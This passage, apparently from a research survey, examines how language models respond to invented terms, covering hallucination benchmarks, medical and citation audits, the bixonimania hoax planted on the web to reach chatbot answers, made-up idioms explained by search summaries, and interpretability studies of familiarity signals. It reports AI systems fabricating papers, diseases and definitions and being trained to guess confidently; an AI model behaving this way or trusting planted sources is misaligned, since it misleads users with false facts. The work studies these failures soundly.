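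A phrase that nobody has written is harder to score if its meaning is obvious. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so a reader can work out that "levamisole dermatitis" would be a skin inflammation caused by the drug. PhantomBench counts this definition as a hallucination if the model gives it without a caveat, just as it counts an invented history of entermolecule chemistry, even though the definition is a reasonable reading of two real words and the history is a fabrication. Such phrases probably inflate hallucination rates more for questions about meaning than for questions about dates, because a phrase can have an obvious meaning without an obvious date of origin.

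The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also adds errors. It classified replies by whether they expressed "sufficient uncertainty", a threshold that people could set differently. It also judged its own replies, since it was one of the models under test. Its agreement with four people on 120 replies makes large errors unlikely but cannot exclude small ones. If it wrongly marked 2 per cent of abstentions as hallucinations, Gemma 3's 73.3 per cent would barely change, but the errors could account for all of Llama's 1.4 per cent on dates.

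Searching replies for set phrases takes less computation than using a judge model. *HALoGEN* (2025), a broader set of hallucination tests, counts a reply as an abstention if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I don't" and "Unfortunately,". The same reply always gets the same verdict, but this method would wrongly count a reply that began "Unfortunately, entermolecule chemistry is still a young field" as an abstention and would miss "No such field exists". A judge model should classify both correctly.

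### Other benchmarks and newer models

Earlier benchmarks that used invented concepts include UnknownBench and HypoTermQA, both from 2024, and HalluLens, from 2025. Jung and Gonen write that most such benchmarks cover few fields or rely on language models to generate the concepts. A model may be unusually good or bad at rejecting plausible names generated by another model. A fixed list also loses its value once it enters the training text of later models, but Jung and Gonen's program can produce new terms when that happens.

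PhantomBench's results mostly concern small models, and the most capable one it covers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, covers newer models. Its second version has 100 nonsensical questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Most combine real terms in a way that makes no sense, so the model has to notice that the question is incoherent, which is a different task from rejecting a foil. Only one of the 13 techniques used to write the questions closely resembles inventing a term. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* lists it as "plausible nonexistent framework".

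Three judge models sort each reply into clear pushback, partial recognition, or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, which publishes rankings of language models, reports these rates of clear pushback:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

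These figures run to the spring of 2026. Newer models did better in all three rows, though Google's best result was 48 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro, and its next model scored lower. The highest score from any developer other than Anthropic was 78 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Scores ranged from 2 to 91 per cent over 88 configurations, so the way a developer trains a model evidently matters a great deal. Arena also found that longer reasoning did not reliably help and made several families of models worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of questioning the problem.

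GPT-5.4's score of 48 per cent counts only clear pushback, so the other 52 per cent can include partial recognition as well as acceptance. The three judges agree on a reply only about 80 per cent of the time, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-ranked model. A critique of the benchmark, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the scores measure how a model replies more than what it detects. About 6 per cent of the replies in the worst category contained explicit signs that the model had recognised the problem and tried to help anyway. That share is too small to explain the differences between developers, but it shows that the label "accepted nonsense" is sometimes wrong.

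Developers also run related tests themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, has a section on *false premises*. These are questions that take something untrue for granted, such as an invented term or a mistake about a real one. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives an honesty rate on such questions of 76.0 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 80.0 per cent for the later Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore failed about one question in five, although Anthropic rated it as its best model yet on nearly every measure of honesty. Neither these results nor BullshitBench's can be compared with a hallucination rate from PhantomBench, because both tests cover more than foils. Judging by both, the problem has probably shrunk in some newer models but is unlikely to have disappeared.

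### Medical questions with an invented detail

In ordinary use, an invented term may turn up as a passing detail in a longer question. Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this with short clinical descriptions of patients, each containing one fabricated detail. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) ran a similar test in orthodontics, putting 100 questions to five models without web search, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Fifty-five questions contained nothing invented. Of the other 45, 20 were about something invented, and 25 mentioned something invented as a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as a nonexistent bracket system in a list of real ones.

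Allaf and Ozcan recorded whether each reply to the 45 questions contained a hedge, meaning an expression of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged most often, in 42.2 per cent of its replies, and Llama 3.3 70B least often, in 8.9 per cent. Across all five models, 175 of 225 replies (78 per cent) contained no hedge. This share is the audit's closest equivalent to a hallucination rate, but it differs because a program identified hedges by looking for 36 patterns of wording, and because a reply can correctly deny that a bracket exists without expressing doubt.

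The audit's headline figure is much higher. Allaf and Ozcan found a hallucination in 89.8 per cent of all 500 replies, including replies to questions with nothing invented in them. Most of these cases involved citations they could not verify, and the figure counts a reply even if its only problem was a failed database request. Excluding replies with only that problem lowers the figure to 74.2 per cent. By the researchers' own classification, only 13.0 per cent of replies contained something that could change a patient's treatment.

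These more serious errors occurred in 26.7 per cent of replies to questions with an invented element and 1.8 per cent of replies to the others. Part of this difference comes from the scoring rules, because a reply could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained a fabrication. Among questions with an invented element, where the rules do not affect the comparison in the same way, serious errors were about as common when the invented thing was a passing detail (24.8 per cent) as when it was the subject (29.0 per cent).

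The five models also tended to make serious errors on the same questions. Questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of tooth movement led to such errors in 70 per cent of replies when they contained an invented element, while questions about cases and landmark studies led to none. However, a model could describe a nonexistent trial at length without adding to the total, because Allaf and Ozcan classed a fabricated study or person as an obstacle to checking, not as a danger to the patient. As with the three foils in the PISA survey, the choice of items strongly affects the result.

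### Invented papers and citations

Models can be tested with the titles of invented papers in the same way as with invented terms. Allaf and Ozcan included a few such items, one of them a fabricated reference attributed to a real author. PhantomBench has a category of invented titles of creative works, mixed with places, such as "You Are My Heart Places". When asked what these were, Qwen 3 8B hallucinated in 3.4 per cent of replies and Gemma 3 12B in 94.3 per cent, a wider spread than for most kinds of entity. *HALoGEN* instead asks models for references that support a false claim. The user supplies no title, but the request presupposes that supporting papers exist.

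Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three models without invented terms by asking for real papers on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injury and disease. They turned off web browsing and asked for exactly ten papers per topic, all from 2020 or later. Two specialists looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

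| Model | References with any error | References to papers that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 28.3% |

The errors in the first column range from a misprinted page number to a wholly fabricated paper. Results varied widely by topic. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on each of two other topics. Each model had only one session per topic, so the results may reflect chance.

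The request for exactly ten papers may have increased the fabrications. A model that could recall only seven suitable papers had to invent three or disobey the instruction. People filling in an overclaiming questionnaire don't face this pressure, because they can answer "never heard of it". Seifi and Seyfi's result is therefore a fair estimate of how often a model fabricates papers when a user demands a full list, but perhaps too high for when a user asks only for the papers it can recall.

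An identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that most journals assign to a paper), was missing from 54.1 per cent of the fabricated references and 26.0 per cent of the others. A missing identifier is a useful warning, but not with every model, since all eight of DeepSeek's fabricated references had one. Three fabricated references had identifiers that worked.

The two faults often occur together. In the orthodontic audit, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0 citations per reply, of which 15.8 per cent matched no record in the databases. Llama 3.3 averaged 10.8, of which 48.9 per cent matched no record. Allaf and Ozcan also checked all 143 DOIs in the replies where they could verify no citation, and none existed. A user who checks an unfamiliar term by looking at the references may therefore find a plausible list of sources that do not exist. Web search, which these audits excluded, often helps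 models abstain.

### Cautionary prompts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that some questions may have no answer. In 2022, Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* passed on a prompt that told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about real events.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis changed the prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer, and added three examples. When he ran some of the questions with the original prompt, GPT-3 still rejected the nonsense but gave wrong answers to the questions it had answered with "I don't know" under his version. Evidently the model could abstain on these questions when the prompt included that option. Similarly, in Bishop's surveys on invented laws, far fewer people gave an opinion when the question offered them a way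 to say they had none.

Later tests suggest that such instructions help only partly. When Omar and colleagues added a cautionary prompt, the models they tested elaborated on the fabricated details less often, but did not stop doing so. Seifi and Seyfi explicitly told the models not to fabricate references, but 28.3 per cent of the references were still fabricated. They did not test the same request without the instruction, so how much it helped, if at all, is unknown.

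A lower hallucination rate after a warning may also come entirely from a higher threshold for answering. In a made-up example, a model explains 98 per cent of real terms and 60 per cent of invented ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 90 and 30 per cent. The hallucination rate has halved, but d′ is about 1.8 both before and after, so the model is hardly any better at telling real terms from invented ones. It also now refuses to explain one real term in ten instead of one in fifty. This may be worthwhile for a doctor looking up a drug but not for a student reading an ordinary textbook. A test of a cautionary prompt therefore has to include real terms, preferably rare ones, because a more cautious model is likely to stop explaining those first.

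## Invented terms in chatbots and search tools in public use

People who write foils try to make sure nobody has published anything about them, and many tests of language models run without web search. Ordinary users of chatbots and search engines have neither safeguard. A term they enter may appear on several web pages even though the thing it names does not exist, and the product may retrieve those pages before it answers.

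### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models' answers. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that developers train large models mostly on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that a nonprofit has been building since 2007. Her team invented a disease, bixonimania, and put the word where Common Crawl would pick it up, in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed), all published in the spring of 2024. She invented a university and a researcher for the preprints because she expected academic sources to rank above companies.

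The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. It describes a pink discoloration of the eyelids that affects about 1 person in 90,000 and may be linked to blue light. A computer program supposedly recognised the condition in photographs with 92 per cent accuracy, which the text calls impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The four listed authors, Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, and their university are fictitious. The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding "advanced trickery". The lead author's full name means roughly "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

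Other signs are easier to miss. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eyelid conditions. The preprint also gives the wavelength of its blue light as 500–700 nanometres, but that range runs from green to red.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a trial in which some of the 50 participants spent twelve hours a day in blue light for four weeks, and its title includes the phrase "an r-BS design".

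### Replies from April 2024 to March 2026

In April 2026, the journal Nature reported chatbots' replies about an invented disease, bixonimania, and Smithsonian magazine repeats some of those replies. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini described it as "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Perplexity's AI search engine also treated the disease as real.

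The first preprint appeared four days before the end of April and the second came later, so the April replies must have drawn on the blog posts and at most one preprint. Developers usually need months to train and release a model on newly collected text, so the products probably found these pages through live web search, which Osmanovic Thunström also mentions as a route. If so, the April replies are good evidence that no filter kept the pages out of the answers, but weak evidence about Common Crawl.

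Some of the questions named the disease, and others only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström began with symptoms such as pink eyelids, and the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, they suggested pigmentation disorders and eventually bixonimania. When the chatbot introduces the nonexistent disease, the user has no strange word to check before asking. However, someone with ordinary pink eyelids would have received several sensible suggestions first.

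In March 2026, a ChatGPT response to Nature described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, ChatGPT described it as a real disease. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, which may be true on average even if it is not true for this question. ChatGPT's answers can vary because its word choice is partly random and a search may return different pages on different days. The change therefore does not show that ChatGPT got worse, and the first response alone would not have shown that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Measuring how often ChatGPT accepted the disease as real would have required asking the same question many times.

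It is too late to test chatbots with bixonimania, a fake disease, because a chatbot that searches the web will now find articles about the hoax. A correct reply is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot would treat a fake disease that nobody has exposed.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

People also wrote about the disease as if it were real. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients at an Indian hospital with periorbital melanosis, or dark circles around the eyes. In a passage on screen time, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and write that research on the mechanism is under way. The first preprint states only that such research is needed.

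The editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and to a loss of confidence in the accuracy or provenance of the work. The three researchers disagree with the decision. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. The server now lists it as *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) because of "fabricated and non-authentic content".

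Osmanovic Thunström links such citations to academics who rely on AI and no longer read their sources. That may have happened here, but the retraction notice does not mention a chatbot. A researcher could also have found a preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract, which in the first preprint contains none of the jokes. The retracted article clearly shows that an invented disease can get past authors and reviewers, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model introduced the disease.

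Osmanovic Thunström says that the mention of bixonimania in a peer-reviewed journal article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, although she gives no figures for their replies before and after the article was published. This is plausible, since a system that ranks sources by reputation will give a journal more weight than a blog.

### Planted terms and absent terms

Bixonimania stopped being a proper foil once the team published the first blog post, because there was then something to know about the word. A person who had read the preprint could truthfully rate the term as familiar. The search that Jung and Gonen used to keep existing terms out of PhantomBench would still have missed bixonimania, because the texts they searched stop in 2023.

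The correct replies also differ. The correct reply to a question about "entermolecule chemistry" is "I know of no such field." In May 2024, a well-informed reply about bixonimania would have been that two preprints describe the condition and that one of them contains an admission that the paper is made up. A model that gives the prevalence as 1 in 90,000 is repeating a source it should not have relied on, rather than inventing the number.

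Models can also make this mistake about real things. In May 2024, Google added AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to its search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them recommended eating rocks for their minerals, apparently because it treated a satirical article in the Onion as serious advice.

Misjudging a source and inventing facts can also occur in one reply. Suppose that a chatbot makes the following four statements about bixonimania. (The reply is invented, but the middle column describes the real preprint.)

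| Statement in the reply | The first preprint | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| It affects about 1 person in 90,000. | Gives the same figure | Trusting the source |
| Most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. | Makes the same claim | Trusting the source |
| Blue light causes it. | Suggests a possible link and calls the cause "elusive" | Trusting the source and removing its doubt |
| It often runs in families. | Contains nothing on this | Invention |

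The third row resembles what Gemini wrote in April 2024. Gemini may not have added the confidence itself, because the blog posts may have been blunter than the preprints. According to Tangermann's summary, the team presented the disease as the result of too much screen time and eye rubbing. A tester has to compare a statement with every planted document before calling it an invention, which is feasible when the tester wrote them all.

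An experimenter could also separate the two faults by inventing two similar diseases and publishing papers on only one. If chatbots accepted the unpublished disease as real in 20 per cent of replies and the published one in 70 per cent, the ordinary false-alarm rate would be 20 per cent and the papers would account for the other 50 percentage points.

### Invented sayings in Google's AI Overviews

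In 2025, Google users discovered that if they typed in a saying they had just made up and added the word "meaning", an AI Overview often explained it. The best-known case, which Greg Jenner posted on the social network Bluesky, was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the Overview, the idiom means that "you can't trick or deceive someone a second time after they've been tricked once", as Tangermann reported in *You Can’t Lick a Badger Twice*.

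Others tried the same thing with sayings they had made up. HotHardware's *Google's Gemini AI Is Making Up Idiom Definitions And They're Hilarious* reports explanations for "hot hard won't melt" and for "a horse is easier to deceive", which supposedly means that naive people are easy to fool.

The interpretation of the badger saying is plausible, and Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* acknowledges that it sounds like a logical attempt. "Lick" can mean "defeat" in informal English, and "fool me once, shame on you" expresses much the same thought, so a person who had to guess might have come up with something similar. The error is calling the phrase an idiom, which implies that people use it. If the Overview had included a note that no record of the saying could be found and presented this as a possible meaning, the user would have had the same interpretation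 without the error. Jung and Gonen would count such a reply as an abstention.

The word "meaning" probably contributed, because it presupposes that the saying has one, as PhantomBench's questions about meaning do. A user who wonders whether a saying is genuine would therefore do better to ask who, if anyone, has used it.

These examples show that a widely used search engine explained sayings that did not exist, but not how often it did so. People post the answers they find funny and rarely post search pages that correctly offered no explanation, so ten posted failures could come from twenty attempts or two thousand. The accounts of bixonimania have the same gap, because they include striking replies but not the number of questions the testers asked.

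The reports from 2025 don't show whether Google's search still behaves this way. Google has replaced the underlying models several times since then, and it can change which searches trigger an AI Overview. Judging by Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score on BullshitBench, Google's models probably still explain nonsense readily, even if search users now see less of it.

### Web search as a check

A model that can search the web can check a term instead of relying only on its training. If a search for "entermolecule chemistry" finds nothing, there is good reason to doubt that the field exists. Jung and Gonen observed informally, without reporting rates, that the current consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search before they answer and that this often helps them abstain, probably because the search returns no matches.

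The badger saying shows one way the check can fail. AI Overviews explained the saying even though they are part of a search engine and the saying was absent from the web. A search for a phrase made of common words usually returns results, because it also matches pages that contain only some of the words, including pages about badgers and lists of real idioms. The model then receives plenty of text, but none of it identifies the phrase as new. Searching for the exact phrase would be more informative, but even that fails with a planted term such as bixonimania, because the search finds the planted pages.

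Jung and Gonen give three reasons why search does not solve the problem. The first concerns rare terms that do exist. A search for an obscure disease may return a few pages, enough for the model to treat the disease as real, even though it learned too little about the disease in training to describe it properly. The model may then invent the missing details. In this case the search correctly shows that the disease exists, but it also makes the model more likely to give a false description instead of abstaining.

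The second reason is that the web contains much less text in most other languages than in English, so a search may find nothing about a real concept and lead the model to reject it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model abstains whenever a search finds nothing, and that this happens for 95 per cent of invented terms in any language. If searches also find nothing for 10 per cent of real terms in English, the model's hit rate is 0.90, its false-alarm rate is 0.05 and its d′ is 2.93. If they find nothing for 40 per cent of real terms in a language with fewer web pages, the hit rate drops to 0.60 and d′ to 1.90. The hallucination rate is 5 per cent in both languages, so a test that used only invented terms would miss that the model rejects four in ten real terms for speakers of the second language.

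Finally, many systems cannot search. A hospital may not want to send patient details out in a search query, and a security service has even stronger reasons to keep its queries secret. Other organisations lack the money or computing resources. Jung and Gonen point out that mistakes often do the most harm in these restricted settings. A model there has to recognise an unknown term unaided, and they regard its inability to do so as a basic flaw that a search engine only hides.

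## Why an invented term can seem known, in people and in models

A person who reads "meta-toxins" on a questionnaire can't remember learning the term, because a researcher made it up, but she may still have a feeling of knowing it. Psychologists have studied this feeling mostly with questions that have answers, and they disagree about where it comes from.

### Familiar words and fragments of memory

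According to the cue-familiarity account, familiar words in a question make people feel that they know the answer before they have retrieved anything.

Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter studied the feeling of knowing in 1992 with arithmetic problems, some of which participants saw many times. Each time, participants had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or calculate it. That was too little time to recall the answer first, so the researchers used a decision to recall it as a measure of the feeling. They later changed the operation between pairs of numbers that participants had often seen together. Participants chose to recall the answers to these new problems about as often as if they had practised them.

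Asher Koriat proposed a different account in 1993, based on accessibility. He argued that people start to search their memory and judge whether they know the answer by how much comes to mind and how easily, with no separate way of telling whether it is right. In one of his experiments, people memorised strings of letters. The more letters they could produce later, the surer they were that they would recognise the whole string, even if some of the letters were wrong.

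Both accounts can explain a false claim to know "meta-toxins". On the cue-familiarity account, the term feels known at a glance because "toxin" is a familiar word and "meta" a familiar prefix. On the accessibility account, a person searches her memory and finds poisons, the liver and something about metabolism. None of this is about meta-toxins, but she takes the large amount that comes to mind as a sign that she knows the term. Another published foil, "sentence stigma", also consists of familiar words but brings less to mind. If people claimed to know "meta-toxins" more often than a foil whose words were equally familiar but brought less to mind, that would favour the accessibility account.

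Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot argued in 2001 that both processes contribute, and that familiarity helps determine whether a person keeps searching. This would fit the finding that people who know less about a topic deliberate more over its terms.

Neither account explains why real knowledge makes people somewhat less likely to overclaim. A biologist has seen the word "toxin" more often than most people and can say more about it, so by either account "meta-toxins" should feel more familiar to her. To reject the term, she has to notice that she has never seen it, even though she knows its parts well. The accounts also leave out people's opinions of their own knowledge, which are central to the self-inference experiments with lists of finance terms.

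### Directions for known and unknown names

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Researchers look for directions in these numbers, meaning patterns of change that go with some property of the text. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. They proceeded in four steps:

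1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.
2. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that express a token's numbers approximately as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. At any given token, most directions in the dictionary are inactive.
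3. For each direction, they calculated how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. For example, a direction that was active on 70 per cent of unknown films and 10 per cent of known ones would score 0.60. They also calculated the reverse difference, to find directions for known names.
4. They chose the directions that worked for all four kinds of name, by ranking each direction on its lowest score across the four.

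The method was not designed around foils, since most of the unknown names belong to real things that a small model could not describe. However, the direction for unknown names was also active on three altered versions of real names, "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". People who half know a real term are especially likely to claim to know foils of this kind, yet the model internally represented these as unfamiliar. The three names are illustrations, so they do not show how often the direction is active on such foils.

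The researchers then strengthened each direction by adding a large multiple of it to the model's numbers while the model answered questions. They tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. With the "unknown" direction strengthened, it declined almost all of them, and in a separate example it declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player whom it had otherwise declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

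The study also included a question similar to those on overclaiming questionnaires, "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although it had an internal signal that separated them from known ones. Strengthening the "known" direction made it lean further towards "yes".

Inside the model, recognising a name appears to come before recalling facts about it. Early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Later attention heads, which move information between tokens, collect facts from there. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, so they collected less from it. This order resembles the cue-familiarity account, in which people make a judgement about the question before retrieving the answer.

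### Declining by default

Anthropic's researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced which internal features contributed to particular words in its replies. (A feature here is much like a direction in the dictionary described above.)

One of their examples is the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with a name the model does not recognise. When the model simply continued the text, it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such sentences usually end with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model replied that it could find no definite record of Batkin. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

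1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, whatever the user asks.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the tendency to decline.
3. If the name is well known, as with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model answers.
4. "Michael Batkin" does not activate the features for known names strongly enough to do this, so the model declines.

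When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

Recognising a name can also stop a model from declining by default, even when it has no answer. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. The "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. Apparently the model answered because it recognised his name, although it could not answer reliably.

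The informal Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma 2 2B, when working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet its features for known names still respond to steering as they do when it gets the fact right. A model can therefore recognize even a very famous name and still be wrong about it.

Karpathy and the Eiffel Tower exist, so neither case involves a foil. If the same thing happens with foils, a real name inside an invented one could suppress a model's tendency to decline. This may have happened when Gemma 3 12B explained the "Delta Air train crash", but nobody has traced the features involved in that reply.

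Anthropic's researchers acknowledge two problems with their explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the explanation suggests it should make declining more likely. They also generally had to make features far more active than in the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

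Not all models decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise names, found that some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography.

### Later tests of the internal signals

Strengthening a direction far beyond its usual range can change what a model does even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, so the change alone doesn't show that it does.

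Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked the two directions from Ferrando and colleagues' study for this problem. They first confirmed the main results in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Both directions separated known from unknown names, and strong steering with the "unknown" direction raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent on 400 questions. They then set the "unknown" direction to a value near the top of the range it takes without steering. This raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A value far outside that range raised it by 12 points, even though they applied it only at the last token of the name.

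In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown names. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. If the "unknown" direction caused this difference, copying its value from the question about an unknown name into the matching question about a known name should raise the abstention rate by about as much. It raised the rate by only about 3 points, or 12 per cent of the difference, which could again be due to chance.

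The signal for known names failed a similar test. Gemma answers more accurately when a question calls a computer game "Battlefield Play4Free" rather than "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all of the model's activations at the name's last token from the common-name question to the other reproduced almost the whole gain, but copying only the value of the "known" direction reproduced none of it. So the relevant information is at that token, but mostly outside that direction.

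Che and Li also tried broader directions, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name into questions about known names reproduced 89 per cent of the natural difference in abstention. Copying the value for a known name into questions about unknown names removed only 7 per cent, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, the corresponding figures were 27 and 61 per cent. Familiarity signals probably affect whether these models answer, but the two published directions account for little of the effect.

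In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real things and invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia. From the model's fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of question without error. The model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

The researchers compared a direction that detects invented names with one that makes the model refuse. The cosine between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the four models they compared. Adding the detection direction to the model's internal activations reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, but adding another direction that detected invented names just as well increased them. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees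 towards refusal worked better. The model then refused 73 and 60 per cent of questions in two new sets about invented things, and wrongly refused about 2 per cent of questions about real things.

Some of this detection may depend on how a name sounds, since "Norlandia" sounds invented even to someone who knows little geography. Galeone and colleagues reply that one of the model's attention heads also separated obscure real things from common ones. But the names of obscure things can sound unusual too, so sound could still contribute.

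If the model's replies depended only on whether its internal detection signal passed a threshold, some threshold would let it answer every question about a real thing and reject every question about an invented one. In this experiment, d′ calculated from the signal would therefore be much higher than d′ calculated from the replies. The model has information that could prevent the error but does not fully use it when it answers.

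### True statements after fictional and synthetic ones

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still accept true statements after being given statements that have no truth value in the real world. Some of these were fictional, such as one placing Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. Others were synthetic, with invented names that were probably absent from the models' training data, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

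In the prompting part of the study, the researchers gave a model 100 such statements, presented as true, and then asked whether another statement was true, false or neither. This other statement was actually true. If the model had accepted it without the list but rejected it after reading the list, that counted as a retraction. For example, a model that accepted 300 true statements at first and only 140 of them after reading the list would have a retraction rate of 160/300, or 0.53.

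Across 21 models and three subjects (city locations, medical treatments and word definitions), synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones, with rates often above 0.5. Retracted statements tended to be ambiguous or about technical or obscure topics.

The models evidently respond differently to unfamiliar inventions than to well-known fiction. However, the study does not measure overclaiming, because a retraction is a failure to accept something real. A long list of strange names could also make a model more cautious about everything, which one could test by checking whether it also accepts fewer false statements afterwards. Dies and colleagues counted retractions only among true statements, so greater caution and a poorer ability to tell true from false would look the same in their results.

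### What people and models gain from a guess

People may claim to know a foil because they want to look knowledgeable, especially when they are competing for something. Training can reward a model for false claims whether or not the model wants to impress users. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens at two stages of training.

The first stage is the initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into true and false ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives each statement a probability and one can accept all those above a cutoff. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write many false statements. The researchers prove that, roughly:

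rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

This holds if there are many more plausible false statements than true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they match how often statements are true. Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This share is useful because it estimates how much is missing from the text.

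Invented terms pose a similar sorting problem. Nothing in the spelling of "levamisole dermatitis" shows whether doctors use the phrase, so a model must have learned which combinations exist. But the proof assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the training text, and that text contains few questions about things that don't exist. Kalai and colleagues list such mismatches as another source of error.

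Their second argument concerns the later stages of training, when developers try to improve a model's benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 70 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, one replies "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right a fifth of the time. The guessing model gets 6 more answers right than the other model, but it also gets 24 wrong.

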